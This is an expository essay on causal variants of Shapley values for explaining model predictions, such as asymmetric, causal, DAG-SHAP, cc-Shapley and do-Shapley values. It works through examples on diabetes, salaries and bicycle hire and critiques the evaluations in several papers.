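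For the chain, the symmetric and asymmetric causal values disagree. Setting x₁ to 1 raises the expected output by 1, which is the asymmetric value. The symmetric value is 0.5 because x₂ comes before x₁ in half of the orders, and x₁ cannot affect the output once x₂ is fixed. Heskes and colleagues describe their values as estimates of a feature's total effect, but the total effect of x₁ is 1 and its direct effect is 0, so the symmetric value matches neither. They suggest that the better choice may depend on context, and cite psychological theories for both, in which people either imagine many scenarios and average over them or blame the first event in a sequence. Someone who only wants to know what changing x₁ would do can look at v({x₁}) instead.

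### Working with part of a graph

Few people can draw a complete causal graph of their features. Heskes and colleagues therefore use chain graphs, which need only a partial causal order. The user puts features whose order is unknown into the same group and arranges the groups from causes to effects. For each group, the user also says whether its members correlate because of a confounder or because they affect one another.

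To estimate v(S), a program goes through the groups in causal order and draws values for the left-out features, given the values of the earlier groups. If the members of a group affect one another, the program also uses the known values in that group. If a confounder links them, it ignores those values, since setting one member would not change the others. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, computes causal Shapley values from this kind of input.

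The two standard rules are special cases of the causal one. Causal values equal marginal values if all the features form one group linked by confounders, and conditional values if they form one group whose members affect one another. Anyone who uses a standard rule to learn about effects in the world therefore makes one of these assumptions, probably without realising it.

The method still requires a lot of causal knowledge. It treats all the dependence between an earlier and a later group as an effect of the earlier group. If education comes before occupation, for example, the method attributes to education any correlation between the two that comes from family wealth. Heskes and colleagues note that even a complete graph, including its confounders, may not be enough to calculate the effect of every intervention from observational data.

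### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues applied the method to bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. Their model, a set of boosted decision trees, used seven features: the number of days since January 2011, two variables for the time of year, the temperature, the "feels like" temperature, the wind speed and the humidity. In their partial order, the day count came first, then the two seasonal variables, then the weather. They treated the seasonal variables as confounded and assumed the weather variables affect one another.

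Two days in 2012 show how the methods differ. On 10 October the temperature was 13 degrees Celsius and the model predicted 6,117 hires. On 3 December the temperature was 13.27 degrees and it predicted 6,241. Both figures were rather low for October but high for December. The marginal values gave practically the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. The asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, while the symmetric causal values gave substantial credit to both season and temperature.

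Heskes and colleagues consider the last explanation the most natural, since people tend to compare an event with what is normal in the circumstances. That is plausible, and a manager planning for next winter might well want to know that 13 degrees is warm for December. But no experiment tested whether readers found these values more natural or useful, and the researchers call for user studies.

The numbers also depend on the crude assumption by Heskes and colleagues that the features jointly follow a normal distribution, which can represent only linear relations. The day count determines the date and therefore both seasonal variables, but over two full years it has practically no linear relation to the main one, which runs from −1 in January to 1 in July. With the true distribution, the day count would receive some of the credit that now goes to the season. Because the method treats the two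 seasonal variables as confounded, it also combines values of the two that don't occur together on any date.

### What happens if the graph is wrong

Adding an arrow that has no effect to the causal graph can change asymmetric Shapley values a lot. Heskes and colleagues show this with XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the average output is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 when one input is known. Learning the first input therefore adds 0. If the prediction is 1, learning the second adds 1/2, so averaging over both orders gives each input 1/4.

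Suppose the user draws an arrow from x₁ to x₂ with a strength of zero. The data and the model stay the same, but the asymmetric values now count only the order with x₁ first, so they change from (1/4, 1/4) to (0, 1/2). Symmetric causal values stay the same because setting x₁ still has no effect on x₂, and they would change only slightly if it had a small effect. But any method that uses a graph can give wrong values if the graph is wrong. In the four-graph example, drawing a chain instead of a fork changes the causal values from (0, 2) to (0.5, 1.5), and we can't tell from the data which graph is right.

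Kumar and colleagues consider the sensitivity of asymmetric values to prior causal knowledge a significant limitation, but they credit the approach with solving the problem of duplicate features. If C is a copy of B and B causes C, then C gets zero and, they write, the other features keep their values. However, the other features' values can change if all permitted orders count equally, as Frye and colleagues propose. For x_A·x_B at (1, 1), A and B each get 1/2 without C. With C added, the permitted orders are ABC, BAC and BCA. A completes the product in two of the three, so its value rises to 2/3 and B's falls to 1/3.

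Frye and colleagues acknowledge that it is "exceedingly rare" for anyone to know the full causal model in machine learning, where datasets may have hundreds or thousands of features. Their method is most convincing when it uses a few undisputed facts, as in the census example.

### Credit for arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, argue that the problem comes from giving credit to features. In their example, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery. Its features are the season, the rain, the sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet, but it depends directly only on the sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement. Marginal values give the season no credit, although changing the season would change the prediction. Asymmetric values give it all the credit. Causal values divide the credit, so a feature can lose some of it because its effects are also included as features.

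Shapley Flow gives credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead. Every variable starts at a reference value. An active arrow carries its source's current value to its target, and until the arrow is active, the target uses the source's reference value. The credit for an arrow is the change in the output when the arrow becomes active, averaged over the permitted activation orders.

This can be worked out for the chain with f = 2x₂. At (1, 1), x₁ accounts for 0.5 of x₂, and we can represent the other 0.5 as a separate source, u. With a reference value of zero for everything, the credits are:

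| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| x₁ → x₂ | 1 |
| u → x₂ | 1 |
| x₂ → output | 2 |

Any line across the graph that separates the sources from the output crosses arrows whose credits add up to the full difference of 2. A line next to the sources crosses the first two arrows, and a line next to the output crosses only the third. Wang and colleagues also require an arrow's credit to be the same whichever line crosses it. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains that, under this requirement, an arrow's credit doesn't change when someone adds detail to the causal model.

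The arrows show that x₁ has an effect of 1 through x₂ and that the model gets its whole output of 2 from x₂. No pair of numbers in the four-graph table shows both. But readers can't add up all the credits, because the same influence appears at several points along its path. They also need a complete causal graph.

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that Shapley Flow lets only variables without incoming arrows have an influence of their own. Adding u avoids this problem, but u isn't one of the model's features. Their method, DAG-SHAP, also intervenes on arrows. It fixes the value that one arrow carries, leaves the other arrows unchanged, and averages over the orders in which arrows into a feature come before arrows out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its outgoing arrows, and the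 features' attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

For the chain, DAG-SHAP gives (1, 1), the same as the asymmetric values. The methods can differ when x₁ also affects the output directly, because DAG-SHAP can add that direct effect after x₂'s effect. Credit for a combination of the two features can then go to either.

Sun and colleagues illustrate DAG-SHAP with X₁ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and X₂ equal to X₁ plus an independent amount with the same distribution. The output is the larger of X₁ and X₂, which is always X₂. For the input (1, 2), they report causal Shapley values of 3/4 and 5/4 and DAG-SHAP values of 3/2 and 1/2, and conclude that X₁ deserves more credit. But they start from an output of 0 and then average over X₂'s independent part, whose mean is 1/2, so X₁ also gets credit for that 1/2. If we measure from the average output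 of 1 instead, the causal values are 1/4 and 3/4, and the DAG-SHAP values are 1/2 and 1/2. Equal credit makes sense because X₁ and the independent part of X₂ are each 1/2 above their means. The corrected example still favours DAG-SHAP, but it doesn't show that X₁ deserves more credit.

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, DAG-SHAP had the smallest error on one synthetic and two real datasets. For a neural network on the synthetic data, its average error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal values, 58.75 for causal values and 78.92 for asymmetric values. Sun and colleagues measured these errors against a benchmark they built by splitting each cause into copies, one for each arrow, and computing asymmetric causal values on the enlarged graph. This is very close to what DAG-SHAP does, so the results mainly show that the method agrees with its designers' idea of a correct attribution.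 The comparison did not include Shapley Flow.

DAG-SHAP values also change when the graph gains an arrow with no effect, though less than asymmetric values do. In the XOR example, adding an arrow from x₁ to x₂ gives three permitted orders of the arrows. The direct effect of x₂ comes after that of x₁ in two of them, so the values change from (1/4, 1/4) to (1/6, 1/3).

### Learning the graph from data

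If nobody can supply the graph, an algorithm may learn some of it. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes a connection if the two variables are independent, either outright or once some of the others are known. It then looks for colliders, which are common effects of two variables. Fixing a collider's value makes its causes correlate, and this pattern reveals the direction of the arrows. Two correlated features alone can't produce this pattern, so the algorithm can't choose between the chain and the fork. It also assumes no hidden confounders.

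Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on artificial data in which smoking and stress both raised the risk of lung cancer and made people drink more coffee, but coffee had no effect on cancer. The algorithm recovered the correct graph, and in one example Causal SHAP gave coffee a value of 0, while Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95.

Causal SHAP computes contributions with interventions, then multiplies each contribution by the feature's share of the estimated causal effects on the real outcome. A feature with no causal path to the outcome therefore gets zero even if the model relies on it heavily, so coffee's zero is little evidence of how the model uses it. A doctor who wants to know whether the model is using coffee as a stand-in for smoking would learn more from the Kernel SHAP value. The paper's "ground truth" for this dataset came from applying SHAP without coffee among the features, so a comparison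 with it couldn't show that ignoring coffee was a mistake.

The multiplication also changes the total, so the method rescales the values to restore it, and this can reverse their signs. Suppose the model and the outcome both follow x₁ + 3x₂, with independent features of mean zero. At (3, −1/2), the prediction is 1.5 and every version of the Shapley value gives 3 and −1.5. Multiplying these by the causal weights, 1/4 and 3/4, gives 0.75 and −1.125. These add up to −0.375, so the method multiplies both by −4 to restore the total of 1.5. The final values are −3 and 4.5, which have the wrong signs.

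Ng and colleagues also tested the methods on two medical datasets, one on irritable bowel syndrome and one on colorectal cancer. They added features in order of their estimated importance and measured how well the model could separate patients from others. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on the first dataset and 0.6271 on the second, while the best competing methods scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02. The test measures how well a method finds predictive features, so even a clear win would not have shown that the causal graph was right.

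In *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), the user supplies the arrows of the causal graph, and the method learns from data how each variable depends on its causes. This is probably more realistic than learning the arrows as well, but it still requires someone to know them. Frye and colleagues had already warned that methods for discovering graphs vary widely in performance.

### Full causal knowledge and two zeros

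Even a causal graph known to be correct does not recover the information that Shapley values lose. Suppose that gender and department in the admissions rule are independent and not causally linked. The marginal, conditional and causal rules then all draw the left-out feature from the same distribution, and there is no reason to prefer either order of the features. Every version of the Shapley value gives the rejected applicant 0 for both gender and department, although changing either feature would get the applicant admitted.

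Imposing an order anyway would give gender 1 and department −1 if gender joined first, and the reverse if department did. Either way, the values show what the first feature contributes by itself, but not what the second does. In general, a causal graph can change the 2^n − 1 coalition values or the weights on the orders, but the method still reduces the game to n numbers.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give an example in which the missing knowledge is about how the decision is made, not about the features. A bank rejects women outright and checks the credit scores of men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If gender and credit are independent and both values of each are equally likely, the average approval rate is 1/4, and knowing either fact about Alice lowers it to 0. Each feature therefore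 gets a Shapley value of −1/8, although the bank never looked at her credit. A bank that checked credit first would approve exactly the same people, so the two banks have the same f and the same Shapley values. Telling them apart requires a causal model of the bank's procedure. The method Urbaniak and colleagues propose uses such a model and ranks Alice's gender above her credit.

The causal problem can exist even when no information is lost. For f = 2x₂, the marginal game is additive, so the Shapley values 0 and 2 determine every coalition value and the Shapley residuals are zero. But the Shapley values still don't show which of the four graphs is correct. Publishing all the coalition values of the conditional game, or every interaction term, wouldn't help, because those are also the same for all four graphs.

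Using the right graph can even increase the loss of information. For the chain, the causal game has v({x₁}) = 1, v({x₂}) = 2 and v({x₁, x₂}) = 2, so it is no longer additive, even though the model is linear. Anyone who read the causal values of 0.5 and 1.5 as additive effects would conclude that setting x₁ alone raises the expected output by 0.5 instead of 1. Correcting this requires an interaction term of −1 for the pair, computed from the causal game.

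## Can Shapley values show what causes the real outcome?

A patient ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use this case to show how Shapley values can mislead someone who wants to learn about a disease instead of a model. In their example, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes (Y = 1), and the measured glucose is

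$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

Here C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes raises glucose by 40. Breakfast also raises glucose but has no effect on diabetes.

Suppose the test shows a glucose of 125. Bayes' rule gives the probability of diabetes as

$$P(Y=1\mid G,C)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,43.7-0.4\,(G-0.4\,C)}}$$

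which is about 3 per cent if C = 60 and 96 per cent if C = 20. After the larger breakfast, we'd expect a reading of 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, and 125 is closer to the healthy value. After the smaller one, we'd expect 93 or 133, and 125 is closer to the diabetic value.

An accurate model therefore predicts less diabetes for patients who ate more, and a plot of its Shapley values shows carbohydrates with a negative influence on the prediction. Someone who read the plot as a finding about diabetes would conclude that a large breakfast protects against it.

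### Colliders and suppressors

Glucose is a collider because breakfast and diabetes both affect it. Breakfast and diabetes are independent among all patients, but they correlate among patients with a glucose reading of 125. When breakfast accounts for less of that reading, diabetes is more likely to account for the rest. Statisticians call this kind of correlation collider bias.

Carbohydrates are a suppressor variable, a feature that helps a prediction by removing noise from another feature. Martin and Haufe note that definitions of the term partly contradict one another. They count a feature as a suppressor if the paths that connect it to the target contain colliders.

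Using the suppressor makes the model more accurate. If a doctor diagnoses diabetes whenever glucose is above the midpoint between the healthy and diabetic averages, 7.9 per cent of diagnoses will be wrong. Adjusting the midpoint for each patient's breakfast reduces this to 2.3 per cent. A developer who removed carbohydrates from the model because their negative values looked like an obvious mistake would make it worse.

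Stefan Haufe and Rick Wilming had studied suppressors for years before this paper. Haufe and colleagues observed in 2014 that even the weights of linear models make suppressors look relevant. Suppose x₁ is a signal y plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly, but it gives x₂ a weight of −1 even though x₂ is unrelated to y. If both features have mean zero, the marginal Shapley value of x₂ is −x₂. Wilming and colleagues showed in 2023 that many popular explanation methods have the same problem.

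One remedy from this line of work is to relate each feature to the target separately. Carbohydrates then get zero, as does any other feature that is independent of the target. But this misses features that matter only in combination. In XOR, for example, both inputs would get zero. (Martin and Haufe illustrate the point with the product of two coins, where each input does carry some information by itself.)

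### Several answers for one patient

The patient with G = 125 and C = 20 has a 95.5 per cent probability of diabetes, which is 80.5 percentage points above the average of 15 per cent. The probability stays at 15 per cent if only the breakfast is known and falls to 7.3 per cent if only the glucose is known, because most people with a reading of 125 are healthy and have eaten. Under the conditional rule, breakfast therefore adds nothing when it is considered first and 88.2 points when it is considered second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 44.1 points, and the value for glucose is 36.4.

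Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, propose do-Shapley values, which replace the model's output with the outcome itself:

$$v(S)=E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

This is the causal Shapley value with Y in place of f(X). Injecting a patient with glucose or changing their breakfast doesn't alter whether they have diabetes, so every coalition has a value of 15 per cent and both features get zero. The causal Shapley values for the prediction are far from zero, because the prediction depends on both inputs.

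Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), treats the feature under study differently from the rest. It observes that feature and sets the others by intervention:

$$\phi^{cc}_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(E[Y\mid x_i,\,do(x_S)]-E[Y\mid do(x_S)]\bigr)$$

When we study breakfast, we set glucose from outside. This removes the causal arrows into glucose, so the reading no longer carries any information about diabetes, and breakfast gets a Shapley value of zero. When we study glucose, we set breakfast and observe the reading, which is as informative as before.

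| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 44.1 | 36.4 | 80.5 |
| Causal, for the prediction | 36.6 | 43.9 | 80.5 |
| Asymmetric, breakfast first | 0 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 36.4 | 36.4 |

The conditional values measure how much each fact changes our estimate of this patient's risk, averaged over all the orders in which we could learn the facts. The do-Shapley values are for someone who wants to change the outcome, and they correctly imply that treating the glucose reading won't cure the disease. The cc-Shapley values suit a scientist who wants to find features associated with the disease, whether as causes or as symptoms, without crediting features that only help correct another measurement.

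The cc-Shapley values don't add up to the prediction, as Martin and Haufe acknowledge. Shapley's formula guarantees this sum only when all contributions come from one value function. Here each feature has its own value function, because it is observed in its own calculation and set in the other features' calculations. In the table, the values fall 44.1 points short of the prediction, which is exactly the credit that breakfast loses.

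The cc-Shapley values can also add up to too much. In the barometer example, when both the pressure and the needle are low, the probability of a storm is 70 per cent, which is 52 points above average. Pressure gets a value of 52. The barometer contributes 52 points when we observe it alone and nothing once we have set the pressure, so it gets the average of the two, 26, and the values total 78 instead of 52.

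This example also shows that a positive cc-Shapley value doesn't show that a feature causes the outcome, since moving the barometer's needle has no effect on the storm. Do-Shapley assigns 52 to pressure and zero to the barometer, which is the right answer if the goal is to prevent storms.

The asymmetric values also give breakfast zero, and they do add up. Martin and Haufe object that these values treat causes and symptoms inconsistently. If X affects the outcome only through M, X joins before M and gets credit. If the outcome affects X only through M, X joins after M and gets none, although it may be just as strongly associated with the outcome. In both cases, cc-Shapley gives X half the credit it would get alone. This consistency is a reason to prefer cc-Shapley for finding associations, but its values don't add up to a total that the reader can check against the prediction.

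### The theorem and its tests

Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a cc-Shapley value of zero if every path between it and the outcome in the causal graph is blocked. A path is blocked if it contains a collider, unless someone conditions on the collider or one of its effects. Conditioning can therefore open a blocked path, but an intervention can't, because it only removes arrows from the graph. So a feature that is unrelated to the outcome stays unrelated whatever we set the other features to.

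The theorem covers only features unrelated to the outcome. For related features, the support for cc-Shapley values comes from examples. In one simulation, a patient's body mass index raises the risk of diabetes and also directly raises two blood-sugar measurements. Conditional Shapley values make a high index look protective, for the same reason as in the large-breakfast example. The measurements don't affect the index or the disease, so setting them has no effect on either. The index's cc-Shapley value therefore reflects only its own association with diabetes, and is positive for a high index.

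Martin and Haufe then generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and compared the regression coefficient of one feature before and after including another. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. The DirectLiNGAM algorithm learned the causal graphs from the data. It relies on linear relations and noise that isn't normally distributed. The simulated systems had both, so its success here is little evidence that it would work on data that might not.

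Martin and Haufe's example with real data uses measurements of eight proteins and a known causal graph. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA. High levels of another, PKC, go with slightly higher PKA, but the conditional Shapley values gave PKC a mixed or even negative role. The cc-Shapley values gave it a slightly positive one. Martin and Haufe computed both kinds of values on samples from a causal model fitted to the measurements, so the comparison assumes that the graph and the fitted model are right. Checking the values against the association between PKC and PKA alone is also a weak test, because they themselves argue that such single-feature associations are incomplete.

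The method requires fitting two models for each combination of a feature and a set of other features. It also assumes that the causal graph is known and has no hidden confounders, and that each feature means the same thing throughout the dataset. The last assumption rules out raw images, where the same pixel may show an eye in one picture and the background in another.

### When data and a graph determine an effect

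Nobody can run an experiment for every coalition, so these methods must calculate the effects of interventions from observational data. An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the observed variables together determine it.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the effect of education on salary. Age affects both, and education also affects seniority, which affects salary. The expected salary if everyone had a degree is the average of graduates' mean salaries at each age, weighted by each age's share of the whole population. The calculation doesn't adjust for seniority because some of education's effect passes through it.

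Suppose half the population is young and half is old, with these average salaries in thousands of dollars:

| Age group | Share with a degree | Salary with a degree | Salary without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 40 | 30 |
| Old | 20% | 60 | 50 |

Graduates earn 44 on average and everyone else earns 46, because most graduates are young. The population average is 45. It would be 50 if everyone had a degree and 40 if nobody did. For someone with a degree, the coalition containing only education therefore has a value 1 below average under the conditional rule and 5 above average under the interventional rule.

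If nobody has recorded age, it is a hidden confounder. The data then contain only the average salaries, 44 and 46, and the number of graduates. These numbers are equally compatible with a world in which a degree raises salaries by 10 and one in which there is no confounder and a degree lowers them by 2. A larger sample would give more precise estimates of the two averages, but we still couldn't tell which world we are in.

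Some hidden confounders don't cause this problem. In a standard example, smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and a hidden gene affects both smoking and cancer but doesn't directly affect tar. We can estimate the effect of smoking on tar directly, since nothing confounds it. We can estimate the effect of tar on cancer by comparing people with the same smoking habits. Combining the two gives the effect of smoking on cancer without measuring the gene.

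Do-Shapley values need this to work for every coalition. Jung and colleagues prove that it does if no feature is linked to any of its direct effects by a chain of hidden confounders. The smoking example meets this condition because the gene links smoking to cancer, not to tar, which is smoking's direct effect. The education and salary example doesn't meet it when age is unmeasured, because age is then a hidden confounder linking education to its direct effect, salary.

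Their condition is sufficient but not necessary. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove that all 2^d coalition values are identifiable if and only if the effects of the d single-feature interventions are. With 20 features, an analyst can check 20 effects instead of about a million before training anything. But the check depends on the graph being correct. If the graph leaves out a confounder the analyst doesn't know about, every effect may appear identifiable.

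The data must also contain the relevant combinations of feature values. If no old person in the dataset had a degree, the formula would require an average salary for old people with degrees, which couldn't be calculated directly from the data.

### Estimating do-Shapley values

Jung and colleagues offer three estimators. One fits a regression and averages its predictions, as in the salary example. Another gives extra weight to people with unusual combinations of age and education, such as old graduates, so that education no longer depends on age in the weighted data. The third combines the two and converges to the right answer even if one of the two is badly specified. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 samples, the three did about equally well when their component models were good. When the researchers added errors to those components or misspecified one of them, the combined estimator performed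 best.

They also ranked features in simulated systems where the outcome was 3V₁ + 0.4V₂ + V₃ plus noise. The combined estimator's rankings had correlations of 0.8 to 1.0 with the true do-Shapley rankings, while those of the conditional Shapley values had correlations of −0.74 to 0.52. The two quantities can therefore rank features very differently, even when the outcome is linear. Conditional Shapley values measure something different from do-Shapley values, so the low correlations don't mean they were estimated badly.

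Jung and colleagues also argue for do-Shapley values from four axioms. The shares must add up to the full effect of setting every feature, causally irrelevant features must get zero, and features with the same effects in every context must get equal shares. The shares of any set of features S must also add up to a good approximation of E[Y | do(x_S)], in a weighted least-squares sense. Only do-Shapley values meet all four conditions. The theorem doesn't assume a value function in advance, but its last condition requires the shares to approximate interventional quantities, so someone who preferred another value function would reject that condition.

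Parafita and colleagues consider this approach impractical for complex graphs, because each coalition may need its own formula and its own fitted models. They instead train a single causal model of the whole system. Each variable has a function that takes its direct causes and some noise as inputs, and training adjusts these functions until the model reproduces the data. To estimate v(S), they replace the functions for the features in S with those features' fixed values and run the model.

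If the effect is identifiable, any model that has the right graph and reproduces the data exactly gives the correct answer, even if its functions differ from the real ones. Otherwise, the simulation still produces a number, but another model that fits equally well could produce a different one, so the identifiability check is essential. Parafita and colleagues also concede that their method, unlike Jung and colleagues' combined estimator, has no protection against misspecified components.

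In their tests on artificial data, flexible models came close to the true values, while a linear one did poorly because it couldn't reproduce the data. To save time, the program skips redundant interventions. If A affects Y only through B, setting both has the same effect as setting B alone, so one simulation covers both coalitions. On smaller graphs, this was about ten times as fast as evaluating every coalition separately, but for 100 variables and 1,000 random orders it only cut the time from 26 minutes to 21. Witter and colleagues list all the distinct interventions, which makes exact values possible when there are few of them. If every feature affects the outcome directly, however, no intervention is redundant, so neither shortcut helps.

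Do-Shapley values don't in general isolate the total causal effect of an intervention on a feature, although Witter and colleagues write that they do. In the earlier chain, where x₁ affects x₂ and the outcome is 2x₂, the do-Shapley value of x₁ is only half of its total effect.

The shares also don't explain why a particular person had the outcome they did. They add up to the expected outcome when all of the person's features are set by intervention, minus the population average. A young graduate in the example would have an expected salary of 40, 5 below average. If she actually earns 43, the features account for −5 and something unmeasured accounts for +3. Parafita and colleagues prove that one can assign this remainder to noise, treated as a separate player, if the noise is added to the outcome and no hidden confounder affects the outcome. Otherwise, assigning it would require counterfactual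 reasoning about that person, which they leave to future work.

### Inherited effects and declared actions

A train may be late only because it had to wait for another late train. Making it run on time would prevent the delay further down the line, so an interventional method attributes that delay to it. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* instead measures how much each variable adds beyond what it inherits from its causes, which is nothing for this train.

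The method writes the outcome as a function of each variable's own noise. In the chain, let x₂ = 0.5x₁ + u, where x₁ has variance 1 and u has variance 0.75. The outcome 2x₂ is then x₁ + 2u, which has variance 4. x₁ contributes 1 and u contributes 3, so 25 per cent of the variation originates with x₁ and 75 per cent with x₂. When the noises interact, the shares depend on the order in which one accounts for them, so the method averages over the orders, as Shapley did. It can also divide entropy, a measure of uncertainty, this way.

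The paper gives these shares a causal meaning through hypothetical interventions that randomise a variable while keeping its usual dependence on its causes. The shares then describe where variation in a population comes from, which is useful for tracing delays or faults, but they don't show what would happen if someone set x₁ to a particular value. Symptoms also can't get any credit. Martin and Haufe calculate that breakfast and glucose both get zero, because the noise in neither affects diabetes.

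In *CAS*, a preprint from August 2026, Georgiades and Varnava (2026) restrict the players to actions that somebody could take, each with a baseline and a target level. They use the Shapley value to divide the effect of taking all the actions. Their Causal Attribution Score, which they say isn't a new Shapley value, then divides each action's absolute share by the sum of the absolute shares. If two actions have shares of 6 and −4, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.6 and −0.4 in a signed version. Shares of 0.06 and −0.04 would give the same scores, so the scores don't show whether the effects are large enough to matter. Georgiades and Varnava therefore advise people to keep the original effects when choosing an action.

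In simulations with three interacting actions, the score's average error was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a version that evaluates each action alone. The advantage disappeared when the actions didn't interact. The benchmark used the Shapley formula to define the right answer, so a method that ignores coalitions was bound to do worse when the actions interacted.

Georgiades and Varnava also apply SHAP to estimates of how much a treatment helps different people, in a variant called Feature-CAS. In data from an American experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependant ranked 13th for predicting how long people stayed unemployed but second for explaining differences in the bonus's estimated effect. These are different questions, but the ranking may not be reliable. The estimated effect for one typical participant varied across five random seeds,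 with a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The ranking also doesn't imply that changing the number of dependants would change the bonus's effect.

### When a changed input mirrors a real effect

Sometimes an ordinary Shapley value does have a causal interpretation. Jung and colleagues describe a case in which no feature affects another, the outcome affects none of them, and no hidden confounder links a feature to the outcome. The features may still correlate with one another through confounders of their own. Then

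$$E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad f(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function for a model that predicts the average outcome perfectly. In this case, the model's marginal Shapley values are also the do-Shapley values of the outcome. Each condition fails in an earlier example: glucose is an effect of diabetes, the season affects the temperature, and unrecorded age confounds education and salary.

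A weaker claim holds more widely. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, examine what happens when one changes a single input from 0 to 1, keeps the others fixed and averages the change in the output over the data. They prove that this average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

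- none of the features is an effect of the outcome
- there are no hidden variables
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly
- the data are "faithful" to the causal graph, meaning that they contain no independence that the graph doesn't imply

Here the features may affect one another. The analyst only needs to know which features come before the outcome, which is far easier than drawing a full causal graph. A doctor, for example, would know that a glucose reading comes after the onset of diabetes.

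However, the guarantee for a zero average seems too strong, and is less reliable than the one for a nonzero average, because opposite responses can cancel. In a noisy version of XOR, raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ = 0 and lowers it by the same amount when x₂ = 1. If the two values of x₂ are equally common, the average is zero even though x₁ is a direct cause. Faithfulness rules out this case when the inputs are independent, but not in general when they are correlated.

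Hidden causes of the outcome can produce false positives, and one kind has the same structure as the breakfast example. Suppose a hidden condition causes both high glucose and later heart disease, while breakfast has no effect on the heart. A model that predicts heart disease from glucose and breakfast uses breakfast to correct the glucose reading, so changing the breakfast changes the prediction. Cheng and colleagues point out that a simple test detects such features, because they are independent of the outcome when considered alone. The test misses features linked to the outcome through a chain of hidden confounders and colliders, but they found such features to be rare in their experiments.

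### SHAP plots as findings about the world

Researchers often ignore all these conditions. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked through more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used one of them to explain a model. Of those, 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, and most of the 150 had appeared in leading journals. One paper claimed that SHAP showed which smartphone features customers prefer. Another identified what drives the satisfaction of hotel guests and advised managers to plan services accordingly. A third recommended a predictive model with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard form of linear regression.

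Not all of these claims are causal. Ragodos and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on the easier task of recovering how the outcome varies with each feature when the others stay the same. They call this a marginal effect and treat it as a description of the data. They simulated data from linear functions so that they knew the right answers, then checked whether the explanations had the right signs, ranked the features correctly and picked out the most important ones. The explanations usually failed, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well, and did worse with more features.

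SHAP's sign errors are unsurprising, since a feature with a positive weight gets a negative Shapley value whenever the feature's value is below average. Dividing each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its average improved the results. Many researchers read SHAP from coloured plots, and they would avoid this mistake because the plots show whether high or low feature values produce positive Shapley values. But such a plot would still have made carbohydrates appear to protect against diabetes.

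Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers may use these explanations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them. Scott Lundberg gives a similar warning in a 2021 article in SHAP's documentation, "Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights". Jung and colleagues took their main example from that article. In the example, a streaming company has data on its customers' discounts, sales calls, reported bugs and need for the product, and wants to know what makes them stay. Customers who need the product may use it more, report more bugs and also renew more often. A model could therefore give bug reports a positive Shapley value, even though adding bugs would not make customers renew.

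In a 2025 position paper, Karimi argues that explainable AI is causal discovery in disguise. This fits the papers on hotels and smartphones well, since they used a tool for describing models to try to learn what affects customers. To explain the real outcome, an analyst has to obtain the causal structure, which a more elaborate attribution method can't replace.

The claim goes too far when applied to the whole field. A developer who asks what a program does with its inputs can run the program, and doesn't need to discover anything about the world. A complete causal graph also wouldn't have helped the applicant whose gender and department both had Shapley values of zero.

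Finding what causes the real outcome is causal discovery, which is harder than many explainers admit because discovery algorithms need assumptions that the data can't fully verify. A company that wants to know whether discounts keep customers would learn more by giving discounts to a random half of its customers.
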